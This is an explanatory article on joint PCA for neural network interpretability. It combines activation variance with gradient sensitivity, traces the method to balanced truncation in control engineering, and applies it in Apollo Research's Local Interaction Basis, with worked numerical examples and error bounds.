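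Suppose a feature's slopes at two output positions are 3 and 4, so the sum of their squares is 25. If each slope is multiplied by a random sign, their sum is ±7 when the signs agree and ±1 when they differ. The squares of these sums, 49 and 1, average to 25. In general, the squared sum equals the sum of squares plus cross terms between positions, which average to zero because they are as likely to be negative as positive. With R random draws per passage, the computation falls from order T² to order RT.

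A single draw can be badly wrong, as 49 and 1 both are here, but averaging over more passages reduces the error. Bushnaq and colleagues used R = 1 throughout. They pointed out that it is always better to use computation on a new passage than on a second draw for the same one, because a new passage brings new data as well as new signs. In an MLP block, one draw is exact because the output at each position depends only on that position's activations, so there are no cross terms. In attention blocks, they found that the error from using one draw was typically small compared with the error from using a limited dataset.

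Even with this saving, the gradients took far more computation than the activations. For GPT-2, the Jacobian step took about 24 hours on A100 graphics processors for 500 passages. The same experiment used 50,000 passages for the PCA on activations, so M was estimated from a hundredth as much text as S.

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried giving each output feature a random sign and differentiating the signed sum. The errors were large even with as many draws as features, when the estimator no longer saves computation. They therefore used random signs only for positions and kept the exact sum over features.

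Otto and colleagues instead computed each gradient sample from a new random combination of the outputs. They wanted a small model of a simulated fluid jet with 100,000 variables, and their target was the jet's future behaviour. They ran the backward calculation just 120 times, and more samples improved the results only slightly.

Neither paper explains why random outputs worked for one group and failed for the other, and Bushnaq and colleagues gave no figures for their errors. The most likely reason is that LIB requires a more accurate M. Otto and colleagues reduced the jet to 40 dimensions, so they needed only the most important directions. LIB builds a full set of features for each layer, discards only those with eigenvalues near zero, and rescales each of the others by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the small eigenvalues must be accurate too.

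Small eigenvalues are much harder to estimate. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (Constantine and Gleich, 2014) gives a number of gradient samples sufficient to estimate λₖ, the k-th largest eigenvalue of M, to a given relative accuracy. This number grows with (λ₁/λₖ)², so it is 10,000 times as large for an eigenvalue one hundredth the size of λ₁ as for λ₁ itself.

The jet may also have been an easier problem. Otto and colleagues note that a modest number of samples is enough, whatever the number of dimensions, when the sum of a covariance matrix's eigenvalues is not much larger than the largest eigenvalue. This happens when a few directions dominate. A language model layer with hundreds of similarly sensitive directions would lack this advantage.

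Random signs may have worked for positions because a change to one token's activations has little effect at most later positions, which keeps the cross terms small. They may have failed for features because the same change probably affects many of the next layer's features at once, which produces many large cross terms.

### Where slopes mislead

M includes a direction's slope whether or not the data vary along it. In the three-neuron layer, the neuron whose activation never changes accounts for 98% of the squared length of M's leading eigenvector.

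Engineers can largely avoid this problem because they choose the inputs to their simulations. Constantine and Gleich assume that the analyst has already scaled every parameter to the same range, so a large slope along a parameter implies a large effect. A network's activations haven't been scaled this way, and their units are partly arbitrary. Dividing a ReLU neuron's activations by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. But the neuron's mean squared slope rises a hundredfold, which may move it to the top of the ranking. The ranking is therefore not a reliable guide to function unless it also accounts for how much the activations vary.

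Slopes are also local, so M can miss a response that happens between the data points. Suppose a later unit computes the sigmoid function F = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Let a be −10 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half. The output switches between almost 0 and almost 1 depending on a, so its variance is about 0.25. But the slope at both points is only about 0.000045, which makes the mean squared slope about 2 × 10⁻⁹. For a linear target, the variance of the output equals the variance of a times the squared slope. Here the variance of a is 100, so that formula gives about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is about a million times too small.

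The estimate's accuracy for a sigmoid depends on how the inputs are distributed. If a takes every value between −10 and 10 equally often, some inputs fall on the steep part of the curve. The mean squared slope is then about 0.0083 and the variance of a is about 33, so their product is 0.28, reasonably close to the output's true variance of 0.20. The estimate fails when the data form two clusters on either side of the transition, a case that the error bound in the next section excludes by assuming normally distributed activations. A hard threshold is worse, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Constantine and colleagues similarly warned that a step function's variation can be confined to a region so small that the sampled gradients miss it.

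This could happen in many places in a language model. An attention head that puts 99.99% of its attention on one token barely changes its pattern when the activations move slightly, but a different sentence could make it attend to another token. A feature that is either present or absent would also tend to produce two clusters of activations, and a later layer whose output depends only on whether the feature is present may barely respond to small changes around either cluster.

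Averaging the slopes along a path between two activation vectors avoids the problem. In the sigmoid example, the average slope between −10 and 10 is about 0.05, and multiplying it by the distance of 20 gives the full change of about 1. Bushnaq and colleagues used such averages, called integrated gradients, to measure the connections between features they had already found. But they found those features using M, with slopes taken only at the data points, so LIB could still overlook a direction that works like a switch.

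## Combining activation variance and gradient sensitivity

Joint PCA ranks directions by the eigenvalues of SM, the product of the activation covariance and the gradient covariance. Multiplying the two matrices cancels the arbitrary units of the activations. When the target is linear, these eigenvalues sum to the variance of the output.

Suppose a layer has four independent coordinates, a₁ to a₄, each with mean zero, and the target has two components, F₁ = a₂ + 20a₃ and F₂ = 50a₄.

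| Coordinate | Variance | Slope of the target | Output variance produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₃ | 0.01 | 20 | 4 |
| a₄ | 0.000001 | 50 | 0.0025 |

Because the coordinates are independent, each one adds its variance times its squared slope to the output variance, for a total of 5.0025.

Ordinary PCA's first component is a₁, which has 99% of the activation variance but produces none of the output variance. Its second component is a₂, and the two together account for about 20% of the output variance. PCA on the gradients alone starts with a₄, where the target is steepest, but a₄ varies so little that it produces only 0.05% of the output variance. The next gradient direction is the one F₁ depends on, so two gradient directions would be enough here. Joint PCA's first direction alone accounts for 99.95% of the output variance.

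### Whitening and rotating the activations

The first way to compute joint PCA starts by centring the activations and whitening them:

b = S^(−1/2)(a − ā).

S^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is S, and S^(−1/2) is its inverse. In the example, S^(1/2) has 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.001 on its diagonal, so whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. After whitening, the activations have variance one in every direction.

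The gradients have to change to match. Since a = ā + S^(1/2)b, the chain rule turns the Jacobian J into JS^(1/2), and the gradient covariance M becomes S^(1/2)MS^(1/2). In the example,

M = [0, 0, 0, 0; 0, 1, 20, 0; 0, 20, 400, 0; 0, 0, 0, 2500]

and

S^(1/2)MS^(1/2) = [0, 0, 0, 0; 0, 1, 2, 0; 0, 2, 4, 0; 0, 0, 0, 0.0025].

After whitening, all directions have the same variance, so ranking them by sensitivity takes both variance and sensitivity into account. The eigenvalues of the second matrix are 5, 0.0025, 0 and 0, and the leading eigenvector is u₁ = (0, 1, 2, 0)/√5. We rotate the whitened activations onto the eigenvectors and drop the directions with small eigenvalues.

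These eigenvalues are the joint scores. If S^(1/2)MS^(1/2)u = λu, multiplying both sides by S^(1/2) gives SM(S^(1/2)u) = λ(S^(1/2)u), so λ is also an eigenvalue of SM.

Bushnaq and colleagues compute their features this way. They whiten by rotating onto the principal components and rescaling each one. This differs from multiplying by S^(−1/2) only by a rotation and gives the same scores. They drop principal components whose variance is below 10⁻¹⁵, because rescaling divides by the standard deviation, which is zero for a direction with no variance.

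On their own, a₂ and a₃ produce output variances of 1 and 4, but joint PCA gives scores of 5 and 0 because both coordinates affect the target only through the combination a₂ + 20a₃ in F₁. Raising a₂ by 20 while lowering a₃ by 1 therefore doesn't change the target.

Multiplying the matrices also gives no weight to the misleading direction from the first section, halfway between a disconnected unit and a dormant one. If the disconnected unit has variance 1 and the dormant unit has slope 1, then S = [1, 0; 0, 0] and M = [0, 0; 0, 1], and their product is a matrix of zeros. Multiplying the direction's variance, ½, by its squared slope, also ½, would instead give ¼ and make the direction appear to matter.

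Joint PCA can still overrate a direction when the target is nonlinear, because S and M are averaged over the inputs separately. Suppose F = ga, where g is a gate. On half the inputs, g is 0 and a is either 1 or −1, equally often. On the other half, g is 1 and a is 0. F is then 0 on every input, but a has variance ½ and the mean squared slope of F with respect to a is also ½, so the joint score of a is 0.25. The score is positive even though a varies only on inputs where F doesn't depend on it. In language models, context often determines whether a feature matters, so some joint scores may be too high for this reason.

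### Reading and writing vectors

In ordinary PCA, one unit vector both extracts a component's value from the activations and puts it back. Joint PCA needs two vectors for this. The value of feature i is the whitened activation along uᵢ, or uᵢᵀS^(−1/2)(a − ā), so its reading vector is rᵢ = S^(−1/2)uᵢ. Putting the value back means undoing the whitening, so its writing vector is wᵢ = S^(1/2)uᵢ. For the first feature in the example,

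r₁ = (0, 1, 20, 0)/√5 and w₁ = (0, 1, 0.2, 0)/√5.

The reading and writing vectors are about 76 degrees apart. The reading vector has to point along the gradient of F₁, because the feature's value must reflect a₂ + 20a₃. The writing vector equals Sr₁ and shows how the activations typically move when that value changes. Most of the movement is in a₂, which has ten times the standard deviation of a₃. The joint score λ = wᵀMw is the target's mean squared slope along the writing vector. Adding w₁ to the activations changes F₁ by √5, so the score is (√5)² = 5.

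Each reading vector satisfies rᵢᵀwᵢ = 1 with its own writing vector and rᵢᵀwⱼ = 0 with every other, so changing one feature does not alter the values of the rest. Keeping the top k features rebuilds the activations as

â = ā + Σᵢ wᵢrᵢᵀ(a − ā).

This is an oblique projection, which moves each point into the kept subspace at a slant instead of to the nearest point, as ordinary PCA does. The slant is chosen to change the target as little as possible.

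Suppose the activations are (7, 1, 0.1, 0.001), so the outputs are 3 and 0.05. The first feature has the value 3/√5, and writing it back gives (0, 0.6, 0.12, 0). This keeps F₁ at 3 and changes the second output to 0, even though almost everything about the activations has changed. Projecting the activations perpendicularly onto the writing vector instead would give about (0, 0.98, 0.20, 0) and raise F₁ to 4.9.

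If the activations are normally distributed, the rebuilt vector is the average of all activation vectors with the same values for the kept features. In the example, a₂ averages 0.6 and a₃ averages 0.12 over inputs where a₂ + 20a₃ = 3. This is useful when the rest of the network is nonlinear, because its response may depend on whether the activations it receives are typical. Zahm and colleagues prove that how well one can predict the target from the kept features depends only on the reading vectors, not on the writing vectors.

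Results from fluid dynamics suggest that using an oblique projection matters in practice. *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (Ilak and Rowley, 2008) compared small models of channel flow built with PCA to ones built with an oblique projection of this kind. The oblique models reproduced the temporary growth of disturbances with fewer dimensions. After comparing the subspaces the two methods kept, Ilak and Rowley attributed the advantage mainly to the projection being oblique.

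Otto and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated jet. With 40 dimensions, PCA reconstructed the flow more accurately than joint PCA at nearly all times, but a model built on PCA did not reproduce any of the growth of disturbances. The model built on joint PCA reproduced the early growth, and its later predictions were physically plausible but inaccurate. PCA had probably kept the energetic motion downstream and discarded the weak disturbances near the nozzle that grow into it.

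### A single singular value decomposition

The second way to compute joint PCA uses the samples directly and never forms S or M. Let the columns of X be the centred activation vectors and the columns of Y be the gradients, both scaled so that S = XXᵀ and M = YYᵀ. Then take the singular value decomposition

YᵀX = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V have perpendicular unit columns and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ ≥ 0. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of one gradient with one centred activation vector. Apart from the scaling, it is the linear estimate of how much a component of the target would change if the activations moved from the mean to that sample.

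The squared singular values are the nonzero joint scores. If q is a column of U with singular value σ, then YᵀSYq = σ²q. Multiplying both sides by SY gives SM(SYq) = σ²(SYq), so σ² is an eigenvalue of SM. The decomposition also gives each feature's two vectors, r = Yq/σ and w = Xv, where v is the matching column of V.

In the four-coordinate example, the gradients are the same on every input, so Y needs only two columns, (0, 1, 20, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 50). Then YᵀSY = [5, 0; 0, 0.0025]. Its eigenvalues, 5 and 0.0025, are the scores found by whitening, and their square roots, √5 and 0.05, are the singular values. With q = (1, 0), the formulas give the same r₁ and w₁ as before.

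If a direction has zero variance, the two calculations can give different reading vectors. In the three-neuron layer from the first section, the target was a₁ − a₂ + 10a₃ and the third neuron's activation was constant. The singular value decomposition gives one feature with a score of 1, which is the target's entire variance. Its reading vector is (1, −1, 10) and its writing vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0). Whitening drops the third neuron first and gives (1, −1, 0) as the reading vector. Both reading vectors give the same feature values on all the data because a₃ − ā₃ is always zero, but the values would differ on a new input that changed the third neuron's activation.

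Which calculation takes less compute depends on whether there are more samples or more coordinates. The jet simulation has 100,000 variables, so S and M would have ten billion entries each. Otto and colleagues had about 1,200 snapshots of the flow and at most a few thousand gradients, which makes YᵀX a much smaller matrix. For a language model, there are more samples than coordinates. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 coordinates, and Bushnaq and colleagues collected activations from 51 million tokens, so it is easier to keep running totals for two 768 × 768 matrices and then whiten.

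### Changing the units of the activations

Suppose we measure a₃ in units a thousand times smaller. The network still computes the same function, but the values of a₃ grow by a factor of 1,000, so its variance rises from 0.01 to 10,000 and its slope falls from 20 to 0.02.

In ordinary PCA, a₃ moves from third place to first, with 99% of the activation variance. The first component now explains 80% of the output variance, up from zero. The joint scores do not change. The standard deviation of a₃ is now 100, and 100 × 0.02 is 2, the same as 0.1 × 20, so the whitened gradient covariance and its eigenvalues stay the same.

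The same holds for any invertible linear change of coordinates, including rotations and mixtures of coordinates. Let ã = Ta, where T is an invertible matrix. The activation covariance becomes TSTᵀ. By the chain rule, the Jacobian becomes JT⁻¹, so the gradient covariance becomes (T⁻¹)ᵀMT⁻¹. Their product is

TSTᵀ(T⁻¹)ᵀMT⁻¹ = T(SM)T⁻¹.

This matrix has the same eigenvalues as SM. The writing vectors become Tw and the reading vectors become (T⁻¹)ᵀr, so each feature keeps its value on every input. A shorter proof uses the samples. Each activation vector is multiplied by T and each gradient by (T⁻¹)ᵀ. These factors cancel in every dot product between a gradient and an activation vector, so YᵀX does not change.

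The ranking still depends on the choice of target and on the units and weights of its components. For example, multiplying F₂ by 1,000 would raise a₄'s score from 0.0025 to 2,500 and put it first. No property of the activations can determine which target or weights to use.

### Where the method comes from

Control engineers developed most of this algebra for a different purpose. In 1981 Moore introduced balanced truncation in a paper called *Principal component analysis in linear systems*. The aim was to replace a large model of a physical system with a smaller one that responds to inputs in nearly the same way. The large model has a state x, inputs u and outputs y, and follows the equations

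ẋ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx,

where ẋ is the rate of change of x.

Balanced truncation summarises such a system in two matrices, called Gramians. The controllability Gramian measures how strongly inputs move the state in each direction. Engineers can estimate it by applying a brief input pulse and averaging the outer products of the states that follow. The observability Gramian, W, measures how much output each direction produces. If the system starts in state v and receives no further input, the total squared output is vᵀWv. The two Gramians correspond to S and M respectively.

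Keeping only the states that inputs excite most, much as PCA does, would discard states that inputs barely excite but that strongly affect the output. Moore instead chose coordinates in which the two Gramians are equal and diagonal, so each state is as easy to excite as it is to observe. One can then drop the states with the smallest diagonal entries. The diagonal entries are the Hankel singular values, and their squares are the eigenvalues of the product of the Gramians.

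Otto and colleagues observed that Zahm and colleagues' formulation of joint PCA is the same procedure, with S and M in place of the Gramians. In balanced coordinates, the first feature of the four-coordinate example has variance √5 and mean squared slope √5. In whitened coordinates, it has variance 1 and mean squared slope 5. The product is 5 in both cases, so the joint score is the same.

Control engineers also learned not to reduce the two Gramians separately. Ilak and Rowley discuss a method that reduces each Gramian to its leading directions before balancing them. It gives worse results because a state that inputs hardly excite may still strongly affect the output. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake by keeping only enough principal components to explain 99.99% of the activation variance before looking at gradients. In the four-coordinate example, this would keep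 a₁ and a₂ and lose about 80% of the output variance. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the problem by setting their variance cutoff extremely low.

One way to extend balanced truncation to nonlinear systems is to start the system from states displaced by various finite amounts and record the outputs, as Condon and Ivanov do in *Empirical balanced truncation of nonlinear systems*. This can reveal responses that gradients miss, such as a switch that flips only after a large enough change. But the number of simulations grows with the number of coordinates, so Otto and colleagues used gradients for the jet.

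### When joint PCA gives the same answer as a simpler method

If the target is equally sensitive in every direction, M is a constant c times the identity matrix, so SM = cS and joint PCA ranks directions as ordinary PCA does. If the activations vary equally in every direction, S is a multiple of the identity, and joint PCA gives the same ranking as PCA on the gradients alone.

Zahm and colleagues simulated diffusion across a square, with 3,252 input coordinates describing how easily material spreads at each point. When the target was the solution over the whole square, the eigenvalues of M were nearly equal, which is close to the first case, and PCA did about as well as joint PCA. When the target was the solution in a small central region, the eigenvalues of M fell off quickly, and joint PCA reached an error of 10⁻⁴ with 150 directions, while PCA needed 300.

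Luo, O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues (2025) later found similar results on similar equations in *Dimension reduction for derivative-informed operator learning*, where they trained neural networks to predict the solutions from a reduced set of inputs. Choosing the inputs with gradients gave accurate predictions, but PCA could do worse without enough directions and training samples. For normally distributed inputs, their gradient-based directions are the same as those of Zahm and colleagues.

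The advantage of joint PCA in a neural network should likewise depend on the target. If the target responds to nearly everything in a layer, joint PCA may rank directions much as PCA does. A narrow target is more likely to change the ranking.

### A bound on the output error

The joint scores come with a guarantee about the target, which PCA's reconstruction theorem does not provide. Suppose the activations are normally distributed and an analyst keeps the top k features. Let F̂ be the best prediction of the target from those features alone. Zahm and colleagues prove that

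E‖F(a) − F̂‖² ≤ λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d,

where E is the average over the activations. The mean squared output error is at most the sum of the discarded scores.

The proof relies on the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which applies to a vector b of independent normal variables with variance one. The variance of any smooth function of b is at most the sum of its mean squared slopes with respect to each variable. A function that changes a lot must be steep somewhere, and the normal density is positive everywhere, so the steep regions always contribute to the mean.

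Whitening turns normally distributed activations into independent standard normal variables, and rotating them keeps them independent. With the k kept features fixed, the best prediction of F is its average over the discarded features, and the mean squared error is F's variance over those features. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, this variance is at most the mean squared slope of F along the discarded features. Averaging this bound over the kept features and summing over F's components bounds the total error by the sum of uⱼᵀS^(1/2)MS^(1/2)uⱼ over the discarded features, where each term is a joint score. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other choice of k directions gives a smaller bound.

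Zahm and colleagues show that this bound is never larger than PCA's bound, which is the discarded variance times the square of the target's steepest slope. In the four-coordinate example, keeping one direction gives PCA a bound of about 2,525 and a true error of 5.0025. For joint PCA, both are 0.0025. For nonlinear targets, a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error, so comparing the bounds does not prove that joint PCA does better.

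The bound is exact for linear targets but can be loose for others. In the earlier example, F = a²/2, where a has mean zero and variance 100. If a is also normally distributed, the mean squared slope is 100, so the joint score is 100 × 100 = 10,000, but the variance of F is 5,000.

The general pattern appears when we write a function of one normal variable b as a constant plus a weighted sum of the uncorrelated polynomials b, b² − 1, b³ − 3b and so on. The mean squared slope of the polynomial of degree n is n times its variance. The joint PCA score is therefore right for the linear part, twice as large as it should be for the quadratic part and three times as large for the cubic part, so it overstates the importance of rapid variation in the function.

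If the target function oscillates enough, joint PCA can rank directions in the wrong order. Zahm and colleagues analyse sums of sine waves and find cases in which minimising the bound selects the worst possible directions. One such target is F = sin(b₁) + ½sin(4b₂). The first term has variance 0.43 and the second only 0.125, but the second is steeper. Joint PCA therefore scores b₂ at 2.0 and b₁ at 0.57, so keeping only the top-scoring direction would discard b₁, which accounts for most of the variance in F.

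The guarantee also assumes the best possible prediction from the kept features, which ablations usually don't test. In the a²/2 example, the best prediction after dropping a is the average of F, which is 50, and its mean squared error is 5,000. Setting a to its mean of zero instead gives F = 0 on every input, with a mean squared error of 7,500. Zahm and colleagues show that filling in the discarded features with one random draw, used for every input, on average doubles the smallest possible squared error, but the theorem does not cover setting those features to their means.

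### Activations that are not normally distributed

Real activations are not normally distributed, and how much this matters depends on the shape of their distribution. Many distributions satisfy a weaker version of the Poincaré inequality, in which a function's variance is at most a constant C times its mean squared slope. *Gradient-based collective and structured nonlinear dimension reduction with quadratic surrogates* (2026) gives an upper limit of D²/π² on C for points spread evenly over a convex region of diameter D. In the previous section's sigmoid example, with activations spread evenly between −10 and 10, this bounds the variance at 0.34, while the true variance is 0.20.

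If the activations form separate clusters with nothing between them, no finite C works. This is why the sigmoid example with all activations at −10 or 10 had a score about a million times smaller than the output variance. Distributions with very heavy tails satisfy only a weaker inequality that weights some regions more than others.

*Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth, 2019) studies distributions for which the usual argument fails because C has no upper limit. Independent exponential variables are one example, even though their distribution has no gaps. The paper proves a weaker guarantee for such distributions, in which the error bound shrinks more slowly as the discarded part of the gradient shrinks.

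Language models probably violate the assumption in several ways. Massive activations make a few tokens extreme outliers, and a feature that is absent on most tokens and strong on a few is far from normally distributed. For these models, it is safer to use the joint scores to rank directions for testing than to treat them as a bound on the error.

Transformers raise another difficulty because the output also depends on the activations of tokens other than the one under study. Otto and colleagues extend the theorem to targets with extra inputs that the analyst does not reduce, and it holds unchanged if all the inputs are jointly normal. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) allows the extra inputs to have any distribution, provided they are independent of the ones being reduced. The activations of neighbouring tokens are neither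 normal nor independent, so they don't meet either condition.

### Centring and the number of directions

Centring the activations can change the ranking. Suppose a₄ in the four-coordinate example had a mean of 1 and the same tiny variance. Without centring, its entry in S would be the average of a₄², which is about 1, and its score would be about 2,500. Joint PCA would rank it far ahead of the direction that drives F₁, even though a₄ barely varies. The error bound would still hold, but it would be about 2,500, while the true error is 0.0025.

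Otto and colleagues measure S around the origin, which made sense for the jet because they had already subtracted the steady flow, so zero meant an undisturbed jet. The origin of a network's activation space rarely has such a clear meaning, so the mean is usually the better reference point.

The error bound suggests choosing k by keeping directions until the discarded scores add up to less than some tolerance. In the four-coordinate example, one direction keeps the error below 0.1% of the output variance, and two remove it entirely. This rule can keep too few directions if M is estimated from few gradients, because small samples make the discarded scores look smaller than they are, as Zahm and colleagues found.

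The rule can also keep too many directions. For example, if F = b₁ + 0.01 sin(100b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are independent normal variables with variance one, their scores are 1 and 0.5. The variable b₂ has a third of the total score but produces only 0.005% of the output variance. A slow decline in the scores therefore does not prove that the target needs many directions.

It is more reliable to try several values of k and measure the error on held-out data. *Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information* (2021) does this for a related method that uses curved coordinates, and reports no way to choose the number of dimensions in advance. Two or three dimensions could work best with few samples, while with many samples it could be better not to reduce the dimension at all. For a language model, the equivalent test is to rebuild the activations from the top k features,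 run the remaining layers and compare the loss on held-out text with that of the original model.

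## The Local Interaction Basis: applying the method to every layer

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) applies joint PCA to each layer of a network in turn, with the next layer's features as the target. Apollo Research arrived at it by asking which changes to a network's weights would leave its behaviour the same.

### Weights that can change freely

Bushnaq and colleagues started from the idea that training lowers the loss, so the way the loss depends on the weights must determine which features a network learns. They also drew on research that links networks' ability to generalise to new data with how much the weights around a solution can vary without raising the loss.

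Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a network degenerate when many settings of its weights implement the same function. For example, two of the weight matrices in an attention head affect the output only through their product, so doubling the first and halving the second has no effect. Someone who reads the weights directly can't tell which of their values matter, and the paper conjectures that a representation without this degeneracy would be easier to interpret.

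To find weight changes that don't affect the network's outputs, the paper defines a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the original network and a copy with altered weights. The training loss is less suitable because two networks can make different predictions and still have the same average loss. The behavioural loss is zero at the original weights and can't be negative, so its Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, determines how it responds to small weight changes. If the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, a small step along the corresponding eigenvector doesn't change the outputs to first order.

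Suppose a layer's activations a feed into the next layer through p = Wa, and let F be the network's final output. The weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies aⱼ and adds the result to pᵢ, so by the chain rule

∂Fₒ/∂Wᵢⱼ = gₒᵢaⱼ, where gₒᵢ = ∂Fₒ/∂pᵢ.

Each weight's gradient is an incoming activation multiplied by a gradient passed back from the output. Apart from a factor of 2, the Hessian's entry for the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₘ is

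Hᵢⱼ,ₖₘ = (1/n) Σₓ aⱼaₘ Σₒ gₒᵢgₒₖ,

where the sums run over the n inputs x and the components o of the output.

Linear dependence among the activations produces zero eigenvalues. If a₂ = 2a₁ on every input, a neuron that computes w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ gives the same result when w₁ rises by 2c and w₂ falls by c. Every neuron in the next layer has such a free combination of weights. Linear dependence among the gradients has a similar effect. If p₁ and p₂ always affect the output equally, adding a small c to W₁ⱼ and subtracting it from W₂ⱼ leaves the output unchanged, and there is one such combination for every incoming activation.

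When the activations are dependent, c can be any size, because Wa stays exactly the same on the data. When the gradients are dependent, only small changes are guaranteed to be free. For example, suppose the network computes F = (wa)² and w is 0. The gradient of F with respect to wa is then 0 on every input, and the Hessian of the behavioural loss is also 0, so w appears to be free. But changing w increases the behavioural loss in proportion to w⁴.

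Activations that depend on each other across the training data might vary independently on new inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that training often includes weight decay, which shrinks any weight that doesn't help reduce the loss. The weights for an unused direction should therefore end up near zero, so variation along it on new inputs would have little effect on the rest of the network.

The paper describes one more source of freedom, ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs. LIB does nothing about this one.

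### From the Hessian to a basis

The full Hessian is far too large to use. A weight matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has about 590,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 350 billion entries. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make two approximations. They average the activations and the gradients separately, and they ignore pairs of weights in different layers. Within a layer, this gives

Hᵢⱼ,ₖₘ ≈ GⱼₘKᵢₖ,

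where G is the average of aaᵀ over the inputs and K is the average of Σₒ gₒgₒᵀ, with gₒ the gradient of output component o with respect to p. The eigenvalues of this approximate Hessian are the products of an eigenvalue of G and an eigenvalue of K.

K describes sensitivity to p, the output of the weight matrix W. Passing the gradients back through W gives WᵀKW, the gradient covariance M for the activations a. The paper then looks for a basis in which G and M are both diagonal. Such a basis can leave out directions that don't vary, directions that don't affect the output and directions that W maps to zero. Whitening and rotating finds this basis, so the argument about weights leads to joint PCA. The only difference is that G is not centred here, whereas LIB centres the activations.

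The approximation introduces no error for eigenvalues of exactly zero. If the activations never vary along v, any change to the weights that act on v also has zero curvature in the exact Hessian, and the same holds for gradients. But separate averaging can miss other weight changes that have zero curvature. In the earlier gate example, F = ga, a weight that multiplies a has an exact curvature of 0, but the product of the averages is ¼. Separate averaging can also misestimate nonzero eigenvalues, which LIB uses to order and scale its features.

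Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced this factored form to speed up training. They called separate averaging "a major approximation" that is unlikely to be exact under any realistic assumptions. In a small digit classifier with four hidden layers of 20 neurons, it still reproduced the coarse structure of the Fisher information matrix, a close relative of the Hessian. They also found that the Fisher matrix doesn't separate cleanly by layer, although its inverse roughly does. The result for the inverse gives the second approximation some support, because the smallest eigenvalues dominate an inverse and the degeneracy argument is mostly about small eigenvalues.

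Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much error each approximation adds. They trained small fully connected networks on 8 × 8 images of digits and tested how well the approximate Hessian could be inverted. In networks with eight layers, separate averaging accounted for 85% to 92% of the total error, depending on how long the networks were trained, and ignoring connections between layers accounted for 7% to 13%. Separate averaging got both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors wrong, and after 1,000 passes through the data the eigenvectors contributed slightly more of the error. These results suggest that separate averaging is the main concern for LIB too, though the percentages probably don't carry over directly, because inverting a matrix magnifies errors in its small eigenvalues and LIB doesn't invert the Hessian.

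A small eigenvalue doesn't always mean a direction is unimportant, either. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) computed similar factors for the openly available language model OLMo-2 7B. In three of its MLP blocks, they removed the parts of two weight matrices with the lowest estimated curvature, keeping 60% of the total. The share of memorised training passages that the model could reproduce word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Its scores on logical reasoning tests were 95% to 106% of the original scores, but its mathematics scores were only 66% to 74% of the originals.

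Their explanation is that a memorised passage depends on weight directions that few other inputs use, so the curvature along these directions is high for that passage but low on average. LIB's cutoffs are far lower than the one in this experiment, so LIB would probably keep most of these directions, but it would rank them near the bottom.

### Working backwards from the output

LIB starts with a choice of layers, typically the points before and after every attention and MLP block. In the final layer, Bushnaq and colleagues centre the activations and rotate them onto their principal components. They don't whiten the activations, so output components with higher variance count for more.

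They then work backwards, one layer at a time. For layer l, the steps are:

1. Centre the activations, drop directions with almost no variance and whiten the rest, which gives b.
2. For every input, compute the Jacobian J of the next layer's features fₗ₊₁ with respect to b.
3. Average JᵀJ over the inputs to get Mₗ, and find its eigenvectors V and eigenvalues Λ. The eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of the matrix made by stacking all the Jacobians.
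4. Drop directions with eigenvalues near zero, rotate onto the remaining eigenvectors and multiply each feature by the square root of its eigenvalue: fₗ = Λ^(1/2)Vᵀb.

After the last step, a feature's variance equals its joint score, and the next layer's mean squared slope with respect to it is 1.

This scaling carries information about importance back through the network. Suppose the next layer has two features with scores of 9 and 0.01. In the current layer, direction u changes the first feature's whitened value with a slope of 0.5, and direction v changes the second's with a slope of 1. Scaling multiplies the whitened values by 3 and 0.1, so u gets a score of (3 × 0.5)² = 2.25 and v gets 0.01. Without scaling, the scores would be 0.25 and 1, and v would rank first even though the feature it affects hardly matters.

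The degeneracy argument only explains which directions to drop. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the axes for the remaining directions to make the connections between layers sparse, meaning that each feature affects few features in the next layer. For a single input, the singular vectors of the Jacobian do this perfectly, since each direction in one layer connects to at most one in the next. Different inputs have different Jacobians, so no single basis does this for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the singular vectors of the stacked Jacobians as a guess at the best compromise and say they have not proved that this choice gives the sparsest connections.

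A reader of Apollo Research's announcement worried that gradients at the data points miss switch-like responses, like those of attention heads. The reply was that gradients taken along the whole path from a baseline had given "qualitatively similar results". It included no figures, but it suggests that the problem is smaller in practice than the earlier sigmoid example might imply.

### Local and global targets

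The degeneracy paper originally proposed a global version, in which every layer's target is the final layer. LIB is local because each layer's target is the next layer.

In a linear network the two versions give the same features. Suppose each layer multiplies the previous one by a matrix, and all activations are centred. The final features f_L are principal components, so they are uncorrelated, and their covariance is a diagonal matrix D. They are also a linear function of the whitened activations one layer earlier, f_L = Cb. Since b has variance one in every direction, the covariance of f_L is CCᵀ, so

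CCᵀ = D, and therefore C = D^(1/2)Vᵀ

for some matrix V with perpendicular unit columns. The Jacobian is C on every input, so M = CᵀC = VDVᵀ. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the entries of D and its eigenvectors are the columns of V. LIB's features for this layer are then D^(1/2)Vᵀb, which equals Cb, or f_L.

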